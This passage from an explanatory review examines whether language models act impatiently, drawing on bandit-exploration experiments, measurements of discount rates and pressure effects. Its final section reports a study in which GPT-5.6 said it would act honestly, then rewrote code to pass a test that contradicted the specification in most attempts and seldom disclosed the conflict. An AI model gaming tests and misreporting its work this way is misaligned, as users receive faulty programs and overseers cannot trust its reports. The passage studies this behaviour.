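A simpler version shows why patience matters. Suppose a familiar button always gives 0.5 points, and an untried one has a 20% chance of being a button that always gives 1 point and otherwise always gives nothing. The first press of the new button earns 0.3 points less on average than pressing the familiar one. If the new button is better, each later press earns an extra 0.5. With n presses left, the expected gain from trying it is 0.2 × 0.5 × (n − 1) − 0.3, which is positive when n is more than 4. With 50 presses left, an agent that never tries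 the new button gives up 4.6 points on average.

The Gemma models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses. The two larger models tried an average of 6.5 buttons out of 10, and about 9 out of 20. When the researchers made the agents try every button at the start, the largest model did almost as well as the best standard method. This doesn't show whether the model had been impatient or unskilled, because an impatient agent also does well once it has seen each button's reward.

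In a more informative test, the researchers told the largest model to use a standard rule that gives extra credit to buttons it has seldom tried. The model calculated the right button 87% of the time. Even then, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it already knew. It had worked out the patient choice and didn't make it, which looks more like a failure of skill than a preference for early reward.

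Further training on the task's rewards made the smallest model explore more. Giving it an extra point for each new button it tried worked better, raising the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Like the approval in MONA, this bonus immediately rewards a step whose benefit comes later.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, provide stronger evidence that poor planning can look like impatience. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answer questions by following links through a network of facts. Some first links looked promising but led to poor results. The model often chose these links when it picked one link at a time by its immediate score. With the same scoring, it avoided most of them when it simulated where each link would lead before choosing.

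The researchers also chose the first link for the model. After a correct first link, all the methods did equally well, and after a trap they all failed. Most of the damage therefore came from the first step. A longer horizon in the objective would not have helped, because the objective already counted the whole path. But the experiment gave the model a complete map guaranteed to contain a route to the answer, and people who ask an agent to plan a project can seldom supply such a map.

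### Measuring a model's discount rate

Psychologists measure impatience by asking people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. They usually fit the answers to a hyperbolic curve:

Value today = amount ÷ (1 + k × days of delay)

A larger k means more impatience, and a sum loses half its value after 1/k days. Unlike the curve for a constant discount factor, this one falls steeply at first and then flattens, so it can produce reversals like that of the group that planned to wait for 13 units and then took 10.

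*Utility Engineering* (2025) offered OpenAI's GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 now and various larger sums months later, and found that a hyperbolic curve fitted its choices closely. Larger models generally fitted the curve better. The paper concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the curve's shape alone doesn't establish that. The weight depends on the curve's discount rate, k, and a very impatient person can have a hyperbolic curve with a high k.

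*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that the discount rate, k, was three to eight times lower in models than in people. At the paper's human figure of 0.013, a sum loses half its value in 77 days. For the models, this would take between about 230 and 615 days.

These numbers probably don't describe a stable preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models it tested didn't respond to delays and premiums in the regular way that discounting predicts. Some answers may also imitate people. In a conversation reproduced in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model wrote that it had based its answer on "common human decision-making" and had no use for money. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but this one is plausible because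 models are trained on human writing.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues devised a test in which the patient answer is clearly wrong. A model had to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the larger sum about half the time, which would look like patience to anyone measuring only its willingness to wait. Its choice depended mostly on which option was listed first.

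Of the 30 models in this test, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Some smaller Claude models did so with a rule of thumb that failed at longer deadlines. Stronger models therefore fail less often, as one would expect if the failures come from a lack of skill.

### The same question under pressure

Even a capable model's apparent discount rate can change within one conversation. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven recent models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between money now and money later. At first, all seven were patient, with typical discount rates (k) between 0.0003 and 0.006. The researchers then told the models they were under pressure.

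| How the model received the sentence about pressure | Increase in k |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 2.8-fold |
| After it had already answered the questionnaire | 12.6-fold |

With k at 0.001, a sum loses half its value in 1,000 days, and a 12.6-fold increase in k shortens that to 79 days. In a new conversation, the effect came mainly from four of the models, while GPT-5.6, Kimi and Claude Sonnet didn't change. Ozer and Nti think a model takes a repeated question as a request for a different answer, which would explain why the same sentence had much more effect the second time.

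This could matter to someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a payout now or wait for a larger one. Real pressure, such as overdue rent, is a good reason to take the money now. But the user could also get different advice just by asking again with the same finances and offers. The study didn't test financial advice, so how often this happens is unknown.

What an agent says it would do may also be a poor guide to what it does. Ozer and Nti asked the same models whether they would take shortcuts at work, such as marking a failing test as skipped. GPT-5.6 chose the honest option in all 200 cases. They then gave it small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so that no correct program could pass every test. GPT-5.6 changed the program to satisfy the bad test in 86% of its attempts, and it seldom explained the conflict clearly to the user. Two Claude models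 never changed the program to satisfy the bad test.

The instructions told the agents to follow the specification, but also said that the task would count as accepted only when all tests passed. When the researchers added that the specification takes priority and that the agent should report any conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Cheating can look like impatience, since the agent passes the tests now and leaves the user with a faulty program later. But the scoring still ended with the tests, so the agents behaved better without a longer horizon.
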